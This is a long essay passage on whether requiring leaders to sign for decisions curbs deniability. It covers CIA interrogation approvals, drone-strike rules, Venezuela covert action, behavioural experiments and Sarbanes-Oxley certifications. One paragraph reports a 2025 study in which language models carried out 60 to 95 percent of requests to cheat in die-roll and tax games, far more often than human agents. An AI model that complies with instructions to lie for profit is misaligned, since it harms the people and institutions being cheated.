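Six days after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush signed a memorandum of notification that gave the CIA wide powers against terrorists, including the power to secretly capture and detain people who posed "a continuing, serious threat of violence or death" to Americans or were planning terrorist acts. In the summary of its study of CIA detention, published in December 2014, the Senate Intelligence Committee found that the memorandum did not mention interrogation. CIA headquarters also delegated "blanket" approvals for detention to CIA officers, according to pages of the study in *Decl. of Dror Ladin Exhibit 14* (2016), a court filing by the American Civil Liberties Union.

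In March 2002 Pakistani and American officers captured Abu Zubaydah, who became the CIA's first important prisoner. The CIA believed he was a senior member of al Qaeda. At a daily intelligence briefing, Bush approved a plan for the CIA to hold him in secret in a foreign country, but people still dispute who decided how the CIA would question him.

In July the CIA expected to need the president's approval for harsher methods, including waterboarding, in which interrogators pour water over a prisoner's covered face to make him feel he is drowning. It drafted *DCI Talking Points for Meeting with the President* (misdated 2001) so that Tenet could tell Bush the agency was confident of its legal position and needed "to move forward immediately". On 1 August, after comments from Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, the CIA removed the references to waterboarding from the talking points.

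Tenet never used them. On 2 August the NSC's legal adviser told Tenet's chief of staff that Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, had learned there would be "no briefing of the President on this matter", but that Tenet had policy approval to go ahead. The Senate committee could not find out who told Rice this. Interrogators began using the methods on Abu Zubaydah on 4 August and waterboarded him that evening.

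In 1985 the CIA had wanted a president's signature to protect its officers. In 2002 the Justice Department gave it that protection. The attorney general approved the interrogation methods orally in July, and the Office of Legal Counsel confirmed them in a written opinion on 1 August. Rice said she would not object if the attorney general found them lawful. Once officials had a legal opinion, they had less reason to insist that Bush sign the decision. But the opinion protected them less than it appeared to, because the Justice Department had warned that its conclusions might not hold if the facts changed, and the Senate committee found that the CIA had given the department inaccurate facts.

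Several people then tried to have Bush briefed, or later said they had tried. In July 2003 John Rizzo, a senior CIA lawyer, wrote that White House officials would tell Bush about the interrogation programme at the annual review of covert action, apparently without describing the techniques. In August Tenet told the CIA's inspector general that he had never spoken to the president about the programme and did not know whether anyone else had. In May 2004 the inspector general recommended that Tenet brief the president, including on prisoners' deaths. Tenet answered that the director would decide whether Bush needed a briefing. Tenet and his successor, Porter Goss, later told the inspector general that they had asked to brief Bush.

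According to CIA records, the CIA first briefed Bush on the specific techniques on 8 April 2006. By then, interrogators had used them on 38 of the 39 prisoners the committee identified as having undergone them. Bush expressed discomfort at the image of a prisoner chained to the ceiling in a diaper.

Bush tells a different story in his memoir, *Decision Points* (2010). He writes that Tenet gave him a list of techniques in 2002 and that he rejected two. When Tenet later asked to use harsh methods on Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the alleged planner of the September 2001 attacks, Bush says he replied, "Damn right." Rizzo wrote in his own memoir that this "was news to me". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-CIA lawyer says Bush not told at first about waterboarding* (2014), a former spokesman for Tenet said that Tenet did not recall briefing Bush but that Rice might have. Dick Cheney, Bush's vice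 president, supported Bush's account in a television interview quoted by The Independent, saying, "He had to approve it before we moved forward with it."

The Senate committee's Democratic majority produced the study, and the CIA and the committee's Republicans disputed its accuracy. The study relies on CIA records, which could easily miss a private conversation between Bush and Rice, and the CIA conceded in 2013 that its records on the subject were incomplete. But Bush's memoir describes a conversation with Tenet, and only a year after it supposedly took place, Tenet denied having one. Tenet may have been shielding the president, as Sheffield Edwards may have shielded Allen Dulles over the Castro plots. That would not explain why Rizzo, writing privately to a colleague, also believed that nobody had told Bush. It is more likely that Bush knew in general that the CIA was using harsh methods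 than that he went through a list with Tenet in 2002.

Bush's public position seems to have changed. In September 2006, when he acknowledged the programme, White House staff circulated a draft answer to the question of whether he had been briefed. It said that the president "was not of course involved in CIA's day to day operations". Four years later, out of office, he said the decision had been his. He had come to regard it as something he should defend, whereas leaders have usually wanted deniability for acts that might disgrace them.

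A new memorandum of notification naming the techniques would have settled what Bush knew and required him to consider them before interrogators used them. His reaction in 2006 suggests he might have objected to some. Instead, officials treated a general power to detain prisoners as presidential approval for specific interrogation techniques. The Church Committee had criticised the same practice in 1975, and the 1991 law had not ended it.

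The record below the president was no better. Interrogators used the techniques on at least 17 prisoners without permission from CIA headquarters. At one site, untrained officers used methods that headquarters had never approved. A prisoner chained to a concrete floor there died in November 2002, probably of cold. When staff holding Abu Zubaydah warned that they were approaching "the legal limit", Jose Rodriguez, head of the CIA's Counterterrorism Center, told them to keep such judgments out of cables and emails, calling the language "not helpful".

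Congress did not provide the missing restraint. The CIA told the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee about the interrogation techniques in September 2002, after using them, and the other members learned of them only in September 2006. Senator John D. Rockefeller IV, a former vice chairman, wrote in his additional views on the committee's study that he had been part of a "box checking exercise". He believed the Bush administration wanted to be able to claim that it had fully briefed Congress.

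### Who approves a strike

The same problem of broad authority arises when the CIA kills people. In November 2002 a missile from a Predator drone destroyed a car in the Yemeni desert, killing six suspected members of al Qaeda. Radsan asks whether a president may name, say, fifty members of al Qaeda for capture or death and let the CIA pursue "similarly situated persons", or whether the agency's director must get the president's approval for each new target. The law on findings is unclear on this point.

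Presidents have required approval for strikes at different levels, so we can roughly test whether strikes become rarer when the decision moves closer to the president. This tests the effect of approval in general, not of signed findings specifically, because most strikes the government announces are military and need no finding. The government says much less about CIA strikes.

Somalia shows the sharpest contrast. In 2013 President Obama adopted rules that required senior officials to review proposed strikes outside war zones and refer disputes to him. President Trump loosened these rules in 2017, letting commanders decide on individual strikes within plans the White House had approved. The military announced about 15 strikes in Somalia in 2016, 35 in 2017 and 63 in 2019. In January 2021 President Biden required White House approval for strikes outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. The military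 then carried out none in Somalia for six months, and the White House reportedly turned down several requests. Under Biden the annual total never rose much above 20. Trump returned authority to commanders in early 2025, and the military carried out more than 100 strikes in Somalia that year.

These figures fit the idea that a president who must approve each strike allows fewer of them, but other causes could explain much of the pattern. Trump pulled most American troops out of Somalia just before Biden took office, which left fewer forces on the ground to support. In 2025 Somali forces were attacking the local branch of Islamic State with American help, and the militant group al-Shabaab launched an offensive. Trump also wanted a more aggressive campaign, and he might have approved the strikes himself if commanders had needed to ask.

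Other countries complicate the comparison. In Yemen, the military carried out more than 120 strikes in 2017, after Trump loosened the rules, but fewer than 40 in 2018 under the same rules. In Pakistan, CIA strikes peaked at about 120 in 2010 and had already fallen by more than half before Obama's rules of 2013. The *New York Times* reported in 2012 that Obama personally approved every strike in Yemen and Somalia and about a third of those in Pakistan. Strikes in Yemen still rose from a handful in 2010 to dozens in 2012. Obama's involvement may have kept the number from rising further, but it did not make him reluctant to use drones.

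The six months without a strike in Somalia are the best evidence in this comparison, since officials reportedly refused specific requests. But Biden had chosen the stricter rule because he wanted fewer strikes, so the pause is weak evidence of how the rule would affect a president who disagreed with it.

### Venezuela and a president who wanted no deniability

On 15 October 2025 the *New York Times* reported that Trump had authorised the CIA to act in Venezuela. Later that day a reporter asked him why. Trump could have declined to comment, but he said that Venezuela's leaders had emptied their prisons into the United States and that drugs were coming from the country, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Confirms Report He Authorized CIA Action in Venezuela* (2025). At the time, the US military was attacking boats that it said were smuggling drugs. It had destroyed at least five and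 killed 27 people, according to WBHM's *Trump confirms the CIA is conducting covert operations inside Venezuela*.

Trump said publicly that the CIA had permission to operate in Venezuela, but he did not describe the operations. His statement gave up executive deniability completely and state deniability in part. It also fit awkwardly with a law written for operations that the government means to hide. A government can still hide its part in a particular explosion after admitting to a general programme, and the administration did so two months later.

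In late December a CIA drone struck a dock on the Venezuelan coast, the first known direct American operation on Venezuelan soil during the campaign. Trump mentioned the attack in a radio interview before the press had reported the CIA's role. A few days later he told reporters that the target was a "dock area where they load the boats up with drugs", but would not say whether the military or the CIA had carried out the strike. Two people familiar with the operation told the Associated Press that it was the CIA, according to Michigan Public's *CIA behind strike at Venezuelan dock* (2025).

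The same report suggested that Trump might have chosen the CIA because lawmakers would scrutinise a covert strike less closely than a military one. There is no direct evidence that this was his reason, but the suggestion points to a weakness in the law. The few members of Congress who learn of a covert action cannot discuss it in public, so a president who is willing to sign a finding may attract less public attention by acting covertly.

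On 3 January 2026 American forces attacked targets across Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. They took him to New York to face charges including drug trafficking, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Capture of Venezuela’s Nicolás Maduro* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Maduro Capture Shows Limits of Congress’s Role* (2026) reports that the administration did not ask Congress for approval and informed lawmakers only afterwards. The raid was an open military operation, so the law on findings did not govern it.

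Latin Times, summarising a *New York Times* report, wrote that a covert CIA team had carried out sabotage in Venezuela before the raid, and that the agency had spent months watching Maduro's movements and recruiting people to help. In September 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, publicly claimed credit for work that officials would once have hidden, describing how the agency's cyber operations had helped American forces find Maduro. Ellis said that without the intelligence the agency could not have helped them locate and seize him so quickly, according to Defense One (2026).

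The finding is still secret, so nobody outside the government can check whether it limited what the CIA could do or whether the dock strike and the sabotage fell within it. *CIA Operations in Venezuela That Are Now Public* (2026), a Military.com article, reported in January that the government had authorised covert action and had reportedly carried out at least one strike, but that most operational details remained undisclosed. In September, Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee were still asking for a briefing on Trump's dealings over Venezuelan oil, which they worried could delay the country's elections (Gonzalez, 2026, *Republicans Worry Trump's Oil Meddling Could Stall Venezuela's Elections*).

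If signing restrains presidents because they fear having their names attached to an operation, it could have had little effect here. Trump attached his name voluntarily, within hours of the first news report. The requirement may still have affected how carefully officials planned the operations or what they told Congress, but there is no public sign that it made Trump hesitate.

### What a president risks by signing

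How much a signature deters depends on what can happen to the person who signs. The most likely penalty is political, and voters can impose it only for actions they know about. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and *After Good Faith* (Curlee, 2026) blames the Republican defeat on that year's war with Iran. Nearly three in four voters told pollsters the war was a major factor in their vote, and Vice President J. D. Vance said, "The reason we lost is the war." Curlee is a strong critic of the administration, but Vance had no reason to exaggerate the damage. However, the war was fought openly, so voters knew who had started it without needing a signed document.

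Because of the election, the chairmen entitled to signed copies of findings will be Democrats from January 2027, and they have more reason than Trump's allies to object to them. They are still not allowed to publish the findings, and a president who expects trouble can delay notice. When a president cannot run again, the political damage falls mainly on his party and the rest of his agenda.

Impeachment is a weaker threat. The House can impeach a president by a simple majority, but removal needs two-thirds of the Senate, and no president has been removed that way. The House has never impeached a president over a covert action. In 1974, its Judiciary Committee considered a related charge, that Nixon had hidden the bombing of Cambodia from Congress. The committee rejected that article 26 to 12, though it approved three others. Some members noted that congressional leaders had known of the bombing.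 If that reasoning holds, reporting a finding to Congress may protect a president, because the members who received it will find it harder to condemn him later.

Prosecution was always unlikely. Walter Murphy, a Princeton political scientist whom Daugherty quotes, wanted rules on covert action with specific criminal penalties, which would create "a web of vested interests and prudent fears". Congress never added the penalties, so prosecutors would have to charge some other crime. After Bush's memoir appeared, the ACLU cited his statement that he had approved waterboarding, along with the federal law against torture, and called for him to be held accountable. Bush defended himself by writing that lawyers had reviewed the methods "at my direction", in a passage quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Waterboarding and other 'Decision Points' in Bush's war on terror*. Prosecutors never charged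 him.

The Supreme Court reduced the risk further on 1 July 2024. In *Trump v. United States*, a case about Trump's efforts to overturn the 2020 election, six of the nine justices held that a former president has absolute immunity from prosecution for using powers the Constitution gives to the president alone. For other official acts, a president has at least presumptive immunity, which prosecutors can overcome only by showing that the case would not intrude on the authority and functions of the executive branch. Unofficial acts have no protection, but courts may not examine a president's motives when deciding whether an act was official.

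Signing a finding is clearly an official act, but the level of immunity that applies is less certain. Presidents base their authority for covert action on their constitutional powers over foreign affairs and the armed forces, and a court that agreed might treat the immunity as absolute. But Congress has regulated covert action since 1974 and funds it, which suggests that the power is shared and the immunity only presumptive. Either way, a prosecutor would face a far harder task than Lawrence Walsh, who investigated the Iran-Contra affair and did not charge Reagan.

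The ruling also makes a signature less useful as evidence. Prosecutors generally may not use a president's immune acts to help prove a charge about something else, so a jury might never see a signed finding in a case against the president who signed it. Congress could still use the finding in an impeachment, and journalists and historians could use it if it became public.

The president's immunity does not extend to the officials who carry out his orders. A finding cannot authorise them to break a federal statute, so a CIA officer who commits a crime while carrying out a finding may still face trial, even though the president is now almost impossible to prosecute. That gives the agency's lawyers a reason to keep insisting on clear written authority, as they did in 1985, although a president can weaken this incentive by promising pardons.

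## What do experiments show about deniability and signing?

We can't tell from history what difference the duty to sign findings made, because we can't rerun a presidency without it. Economists and psychologists can make that kind of comparison in experiments by giving only some volunteers a way to avoid responsibility. Their experiments bear on three claims that are easy to confuse: that deniability makes people behave worse, that people decide better when they expect to answer for a decision, and that signing makes people more honest. The evidence is strongest on deniability and weakest on signing.

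### Does deniability make people behave worse?

Much of the evidence comes from the dictator game, in which one player, the dictator, divides money with another who has no say. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Kuang, Dana and Weber let dictators choose between taking $6 and leaving the other player $1, or splitting the money evenly at $5 each. Of the 19 dictators who saw all the payoffs, 14 chose the even split.

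The researchers then hid the other player's payoffs from 32 more dictators. Taking $6 might leave the other player with $1, as before, or it might be the better option for both of them. Dictators could find out by clicking a button, free of charge, but 44 percent did not. For 16 of the 32, the hidden payoffs were the same as in the open game, and only six of those 16 (38 percent) chose the even split, compared with 74 percent in the open game.

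In another version, two dictators chose at the same time, and a third player got only $1 if both were greedy. About 65 percent took the greedy option, compared with 26 percent in the open game. Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006), a post on an economics blog, explains that greed was attractive because nobody could single out either dictator for condemnation. In a further version, which the researchers called "plausible deniability", a computer could cut the dictator off at any moment in the first ten seconds and choose at random, so the other player never knew who had decided. Of the 22 dictators who chose before the computer did, 12 were greedy.

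These groups were small, but the result on ignorance has held up. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) confirmed it in a double-blind experiment, where even the experimenters could not link a choice to a person. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu and colleagues, 2023) pooled experiments with 6,531 participants. About 40 percent avoided information they could easily have had, and generous choices became about 16 percentage points less common when people could stay ignorant. That drop is substantial, though less than half the one in the original experiment. Groups may be more prone to this than individuals, since people find it much easier to keep a biased belief when their peers share it, according to *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*.

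A leader can also avoid doing something selfish personally by letting someone else do it. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) had some dictators divide $10 with a recipient themselves, while others had to pick an agent to divide it for them. Agents earned more when more dictators picked them. Recipients got much less when agents divided the money, and close to nothing by the end. Nobody had to tell an agent to be selfish, because dictators switched to the agents who gave the least away.

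*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) measured who takes the blame when a leader delegates. Students in Zurich were put into groups of four: a dictator, a deputy and two recipients. Each group had 20 points, worth about $2.40 apiece. A fair split gave everyone five points, and an unfair one gave the dictator and deputy nine each and the recipients one each. The dictator could choose a split or pass the choice to the deputy, who then had to make it. One recipient could then spend a point to take away up to seven points from the others.

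Dictators who chose the unfair split themselves lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. If they delegated and the deputy chose it, they lost only 1.31, and the deputy lost 3.96. Dictators seem to have expected this, since 56 percent delegated when recipients could punish, compared with 17 percent when they could not. In a version with ten rounds, delegation became more common over time, and recipients did not start punishing it more harshly. Rolling a die to decide protected dictators less than delegating did, and they lost 2.98 points when the result was unfair.

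The recipients knew exactly who had delegated, so the blame shifted without any secrecy. If the public judges as these students did, it will mostly blame the officers who chose the methods under a broad authorisation, such as Bush's memorandum of September 2001, rather than the president who signed it. A related experiment by Coffman (2011), which Bartling and Fischbacher describe, suggests that blame shifts even when the intermediary has little choice. Observers punished dictators less for taking $10 from an intermediary, who then had nothing left to share with the recipient, than for keeping the money directly.

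But delegation did not leave recipients worse off in the Zurich experiment when they could punish. The unfair split occurred in 38 percent of groups whose dictators had to decide for themselves and 39 percent of groups whose dictators could delegate. Delegation did change whom recipients punished for it.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) ran the best test of vague orders in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. They asked 597 people in the United States to report ten die rolls and paid them one cent for a one, two cents for a two, and so on. Everyone saw the same rolls, which were worth 35 cents if reported honestly and 60 cents if all reported as sixes. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and the rest instructed a simple computer program to do it.

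| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported each roll themselves | 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose a set of example reports to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment with 801 people, about half of whom chose to delegate when they had the option, produced almost the same figures. Participants who wrote rules had to state the lie in order to cheat, for example by telling the program to report a six whenever the die showed a one, while those using the dial only had to ask for profit. The results are good support for the Church Committee's demand for "brutally frank" language, though the 15 percent figure probably overstates the effect. The researchers counted moving the dial even one notch from full accuracy as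 at least partial cheating. Honesty still fell by 20 points when people had to spell out the rules, which the researchers had not expected.

A program does what its dial is set to do, whereas a subordinate given a vague order has to work out what the boss wants and may refuse. In a third experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words, and about a quarter asked for some dishonesty, at about the same rate for human agents as for machines. Köbis and colleagues then gave these instructions to 975 people and to language models. In this game and a later one about tax, the human agents carried out about 25 to 40 percent of requests for full cheating, although refusing cost them money. The models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer systems have since replaced, carried out about 60 to 95 percent.

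The experiments show that vagueness makes it easier to ask for something wrong. They did not test how a human subordinate interprets a vague request, the point on which Helms and McCone differed over Castro, because the human agents never received a vague goal like the one on the dial.

Delegation can also make people more generous. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports this effect in a game where players must put enough money into a common fund to avoid a loss that would hit them all. A likely reason for the difference is that players who gave too little could lose money themselves, whereas a greedy dictator harms only someone else.

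### Does expecting to answer for a decision improve it?

The threat of punishment changed behaviour in Zurich. Among dictators who could not delegate, 35 percent chose the fair split when they could not be punished and 63 percent when they could. But a president or chief executive also has to judge whether a plan will work and what could go wrong, and fear of consequences does not necessarily improve that judgement.

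Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed experiments on accountability in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* and concluded that it makes people think harder and more self-critically under fairly narrow conditions. People must learn before they form an opinion that they will have to explain themselves, and they must not know what their audience wants to hear. The audience should be well informed, interested in accuracy, and more concerned with how people reached a decision than with how things turned out. People must also believe the audience has a legitimate reason to ask.

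An earlier experiment shows what happens when some of these conditions are missing. For *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people for their views on capital punishment, affirmative action, university tuition and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some were told their answers would stay anonymous. Others expected to defend their opinions in a recorded conversation with a liberal, a conservative or someone whose views they did not know. Half wrote down their thoughts before taking a position, and half afterwards.

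People who knew their partner's politics shifted their stated opinions toward the partner's views. Those who did not know, and had not yet taken a position, weighed more sides of each issue and tried to anticipate objections. People who had already taken a position spent most of their effort defending it, which psychologists call defensive bolstering. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), a magazine for federal managers, Tetlock said most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

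*Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) applies this research to intelligence agencies. It cites experiments in which accountability made people's probability estimates more accurate and drew their attention to evidence against their views. It also cites experiments in which accountability made people avoid risk indiscriminately or commit more resources to a failing course of action. In Fox and Staw (1979), which is especially relevant to chief executives, decision-makers were most likely to put more money into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board.

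The effects of accountability depend largely on whether people answer for results or procedure. If an organisation judges only results, its members may blame bad luck or manipulate the figures. Tetlock and Mellers cite managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, who received bonuses only if earnings rose each year and changed the timing of shipments to make sure they did. If an organisation judges only procedure, people may follow the steps just to satisfy their critics. Tetlock and Mellers suggest that organisations may need to judge both, with the balance depending on the task, and recommend careful field trials before any agency adopts a new system. Hall (2015), reviewing research since 1998, still found gaps in the theory and weaknesses in the evidence.

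The rule on findings meets some of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions better than others. Officials who draft a proposal know from the start that the president must approve it and that members of Congress will probably read it, so they have reason to anticipate objections. The president often sees the proposal only after asking the CIA for a plan, and may already be committed. The audience's views are seldom unknown either, because presidents usually know what the committee chairmen think. A president who believes that Congress has no right to interfere in foreign affairs, as some of Reagan's defenders did, is more likely to resent having to explain a decision than to reconsider it.

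### Does the act of signing make people more honest?

In the 1989 experiment, the researchers also asked people who expected to defend their views to sign their names, to make them feel more accountable. The same people expected a recorded conversation, so nobody can tell whether signing had an effect of its own.

A more famous study, *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient*, published in 2012 by Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman, seemed to isolate the effect. They argued that people usually sign a form too late, after they have already lied on it, and that signing first would make them think about honesty. In a laboratory experiment, 101 people solved number puzzles for money and reported their earnings on a form like a tax return. According to the paper, 37 percent of those who signed at the top cheated, compared with 79 percent of those who signed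 at the bottom and 64 percent of those who did not sign.

They also reported a field experiment with a car insurer, covering 13,488 policies. Policyholders had to report their odometer readings and could save money by understating them. Customers who signed at the top appeared to have driven about 2,400 miles more per car than those who signed at the bottom, a difference of about 10 percent. Several government agencies began moving signatures to the top of their forms.

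In 2020 all five authors joined Ariella Kristal and Ashley Whillans in publishing *Signing at the Beginning versus at the End Does Not Decrease Dishonesty*. Signing first showed no benefit in five new experiments with 4,559 participants, or in a close repeat of the laboratory study with 1,235 people, more than ten times the original number. The team also noticed that, in the insurer's data, the cars in one group had been driven about 15,000 miles more on average than those in the other before the experiment began. Random assignment should have made such a large difference almost impossible.

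The authors released the data, and in August 2021 Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson, who write the blog Data Colada, published evidence that someone had fabricated it. Real drivers' mileages cluster around typical values, but in this file about as many cars had driven 40,000 miles as 10,000, and none had driven more than 50,000. Many of the earlier odometer readings seemed to be copies of others with a small random number added, and the suspected copies were in a different font. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in September 2021. Ariely, who had obtained the data from the insurer, denied fabricating it.

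In 2023 the same bloggers reported signs of tampering in the laboratory data, which Gino had handled. Gino denied wrongdoing, and Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025 after an investigation into several of her papers.

Even with entirely genuine data, the study would have offered little support for ordinary signatures. In the laboratory, people who signed at the bottom cheated no less than people who signed nothing. A president signs a finding after others have written it, and executives normally sign at the end too. The replications mainly tested where people sign, so they don't establish whether signing is better than not signing.

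Studies of honesty statements have had mixed results. Kettle and colleagues (*Failure to CAPTCHA Attention*, 2017) tested messages shown to 627,242 taxpayers in Guatemala just before they filed online. An honesty declaration had no effect on the average amount of tax declared, though people may have clicked through it without reading. Zickfeld and colleagues (*Effectiveness of Ex Ante Honesty Oaths in Reducing Dishonesty Depends on Content*) tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people playing a tax game. Ten raised compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the other 11 had no clear effect. The wording of a statement therefore seems to matter, and a signature alone should not be expected to make people honest.

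None of these experiments tested whether a signature deters people by making a later denial harder, which it could do without changing their frame of mind.

### How far do small games bear on leaders?

A cheat in the die-roll game could gain at most 25 cents, and a greedy dictator in the 2007 experiment gained a dollar. Köbis and colleagues cite research finding that behaviour in the die-roll game predicts some conduct outside the laboratory, including fare-dodging and deceptive selling, but those are minor offences, usually committed by people acting alone. A president considering a covert action may be risking lives or a war, and the chief executive of an AI company may have billions of dollars at stake. Higher stakes could make deniability more tempting or make a leader more careful, and the experiments cannot show which effect would be stronger.

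The presidents also had different motives from the players, who knew they were profiting at someone else's expense. Reagan wanted to free hostages, and Clinton wanted to stop a terrorist who had already killed Americans. Leaders who think they are doing right have less need to hide the decision from themselves, and signing for it may not trouble them.

The experiments also included no subordinate who could hide a plan from the person in charge, though this happened in the worst cases of executive deniability. Dictators who stayed ignorant had chosen not to click a button, whereas Poindexter, by his own account, kept the diversion from Reagan.

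The results on blame probably apply best outside the laboratory. The students who punished deputies and spared dictators were ordinary people judging someone else's decision, much as voters and jurors do. If voters do the same, leaders have good reason to sign broad authorisations and leave the details to others. It is harder to say whether a leader would refuse to sign something dangerous, because no volunteer faced that choice. The heads of American public companies have faced a more similar choice since 2002, when Congress made them sign for their companies' financial reports under threat of prison.

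## What happened when company executives had to sign?

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting frauds had ruined the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. Their former chief executives said they had not known of the frauds, and Congress wanted to make that defence harder. Regulators have since demanded other kinds of personal commitment from British bank executives and from Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook. People in spaceflight and medicine have signed for the release of dangerous products for much longer. Researchers have measured the effects of Sarbanes-Oxley far more closely than the effects of the other rules.

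### Sarbanes-Oxley: two certifications

Section 302 of the act requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to each personally certify every quarterly and annual report the company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock market. They state that they have read the report and that, as far as they know, it contains no important falsehood and presents the company's finances fairly. They also take responsibility for internal controls, the checks meant to bring them accurate figures. They confirm that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in those controls and about any fraud by the people who run them.

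Section 906 requires a shorter certification that the report complies with securities law and is fair, and it adds criminal penalties. The U.S. Code's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports* (2021) sets a maximum of ten years in prison for an officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet these requirements. The maximum rises to 20 years and a $5 million fine if the officer does so "willfully", but the section does not explain how that differs from doing so knowingly.

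The section punishes people who certify falsely, but it left open whether an executive could avoid punishment by not certifying at all. Joe Biden, then a senator, obtained a letter from the Justice Department about this in December 2002. According to Biden's *Interpretation of Title IX of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2003), the department confirmed that it could use existing criminal law against executives who failed to file a certification. The law on covert action findings does not threaten a president with prosecution for failing to sign one.

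Zito (2020) writes in *SOX 302 Certifications* that senior managers "universally reviled" the certifications and the accompanying report on internal controls, especially at smaller companies that could least afford the work.

### Sub-certification

The chief executive of a large company cannot check every sale and expense, so many companies built a chain of sub-certifications. Each division's manager signs an assurance about the division's figures, often after collecting similar assurances from the people below. The chief executive and finance chief read these assurances before signing for the whole company. The act does not require sub-certifications, but they give the two executives a way to show that they had some basis for what they certified.

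A sub-certification can bring bad news to the top, because a manager who would have kept quiet about a doubtful sale may mention it when asked to sign for it. But a full set of signed assurances also helps a chief executive argue that subordinates lied, and it gives investigators a list of other people to blame. The Zurich students who punished deputies more than dictators shifted blame in a similar way. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether a manager can refuse to sign without losing a job, and investors can't learn that from the chief executive's certification.

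### The Scrushy trial

Richard Scrushy, the founder of HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals based in Alabama, was the first chief executive to face trial for false certification. Prosecutors said the company had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. All five of its past finance chiefs pleaded guilty to crimes connected with the fraud. Scrushy's lawyers argued that these subordinates had deceived him, and in June 2005 a jury acquitted him on every count.

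Scrushy's signature proved that he had vouched for the figures. Prosecutors also had to prove that he knew they were false, and they relied heavily for this on witnesses who had admitted to fraud and hoped for shorter sentences. In a 2009 civil case, which had a lower standard of proof, an Alabama judge found Scrushy responsible and ordered him to pay almost $2.9 billion.

The certification seems to have had more effect on one of the finance chiefs, Weston Smith. Smith said he threatened to resign in August 2002, weeks after the act passed, because he did not want to sign false accounts under the new law. His colleagues talked him into signing. The following March he went to federal prosecutors, and the fraud soon came to light. Smith had taken part in the fraud before he had to certify anything, so the new penalty may well have changed his mind. But the penalty did not stop the false report,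 and he might have confessed without it.

Prosecutors have rarely charged executives under section 906 since Scrushy's acquittal. The charge requires proof that the executive knew the report was false, and prosecutors who have that proof can usually charge securities fraud, for which the same act set a maximum sentence of 25 years. *Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, a law review comment, argues for making recklessness a crime as well. That change would cover executives who sign without looking and weaken ignorance as a defence, but it would also make honest executives more nervous about signing for work they cannot fully check.

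### Did the certifications change company accounts?

The SEC ran something close to a trial of certification shortly before the act passed. On 27 June 2002, two days after WorldCom admitted its fraud, the SEC ordered the chief executives and chief financial officers of 947 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent reports, most of them by 14 August. If investors had learned something from these oaths, share prices should have moved when executives swore them or missed the deadline.

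*Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found that the market barely reacted in either case. Hirtle (2006) looked only at the 42 bank holding companies covered by the order and found that their shares rose when they certified. Outsiders find a bank's loans hard to value, so investors may have learned more from an oath about a bank than from one about another kind of company. Both studies measured what investors believed, which is poor evidence of whether executives became more honest.

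The best-known study of managers' behaviour, *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008), distinguishes two ways of making profits look better. In accrual manipulation, managers use the judgement that accounting allows, for example by setting aside too little for customers who will never pay. In real manipulation, managers change what the company does, for example by cutting research, offering discounts to bring next year's sales forward, or producing more goods than they need so that each one appears to cost less.

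Researchers cannot observe accrual or real manipulation directly. They estimate what a company's accruals, production and spending would normally be, given its sales and size, and treat unusual differences from those estimates as signs of manipulation. Cohen and colleagues compared 1987–2001 with 2002–2005 and found that accrual manipulation had been rising before the act and fell afterward, while real manipulation did the opposite.

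The change makes sense because executives certify that the report is accurate, and a report can be accurate about a company that has cancelled useful research to meet a profit target. Auditors and prosecutors also find it hard to show that a discount or a budget cut was not an ordinary business decision. The law may therefore have improved the accounts while encouraging managers to do more damage to the business. *The Economic Effects of Earnings Management Pre- and Post-SOX*, a later study, found that the increase in real manipulation reduced the value of companies and that investors were slow to notice.

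Newer work makes the pattern less certain. Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, repeated the analysis with different samples, definitions and models, and extended it beyond 2005. They had "mixed success" in reproducing the original results. They supported many of the original conclusions, but the two trends depended on some of their analytical choices. They also found clearer evidence before the act than after it that companies traded one kind of manipulation for the other.

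Even if accrual manipulation did fall, the signature may not have been the cause. *The Effect of Sarbanes-Oxley on Earnings Management Behavior* (Wilson, 2006) lists three reasons to expect a fall: greater legal liability for executives, more independent auditors and a public more alert to aggressive accounting. All three arrived at about the same time, as did the fear that followed the collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen. Cohen and colleagues also found that accrual manipulation had grown alongside pay in shares and options, so changes in pay could explain part of the later decline. Almost every public company had to certify from 2002, so researchers had no similar group of exempt companies for comparison.

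### The Senior Managers Regime

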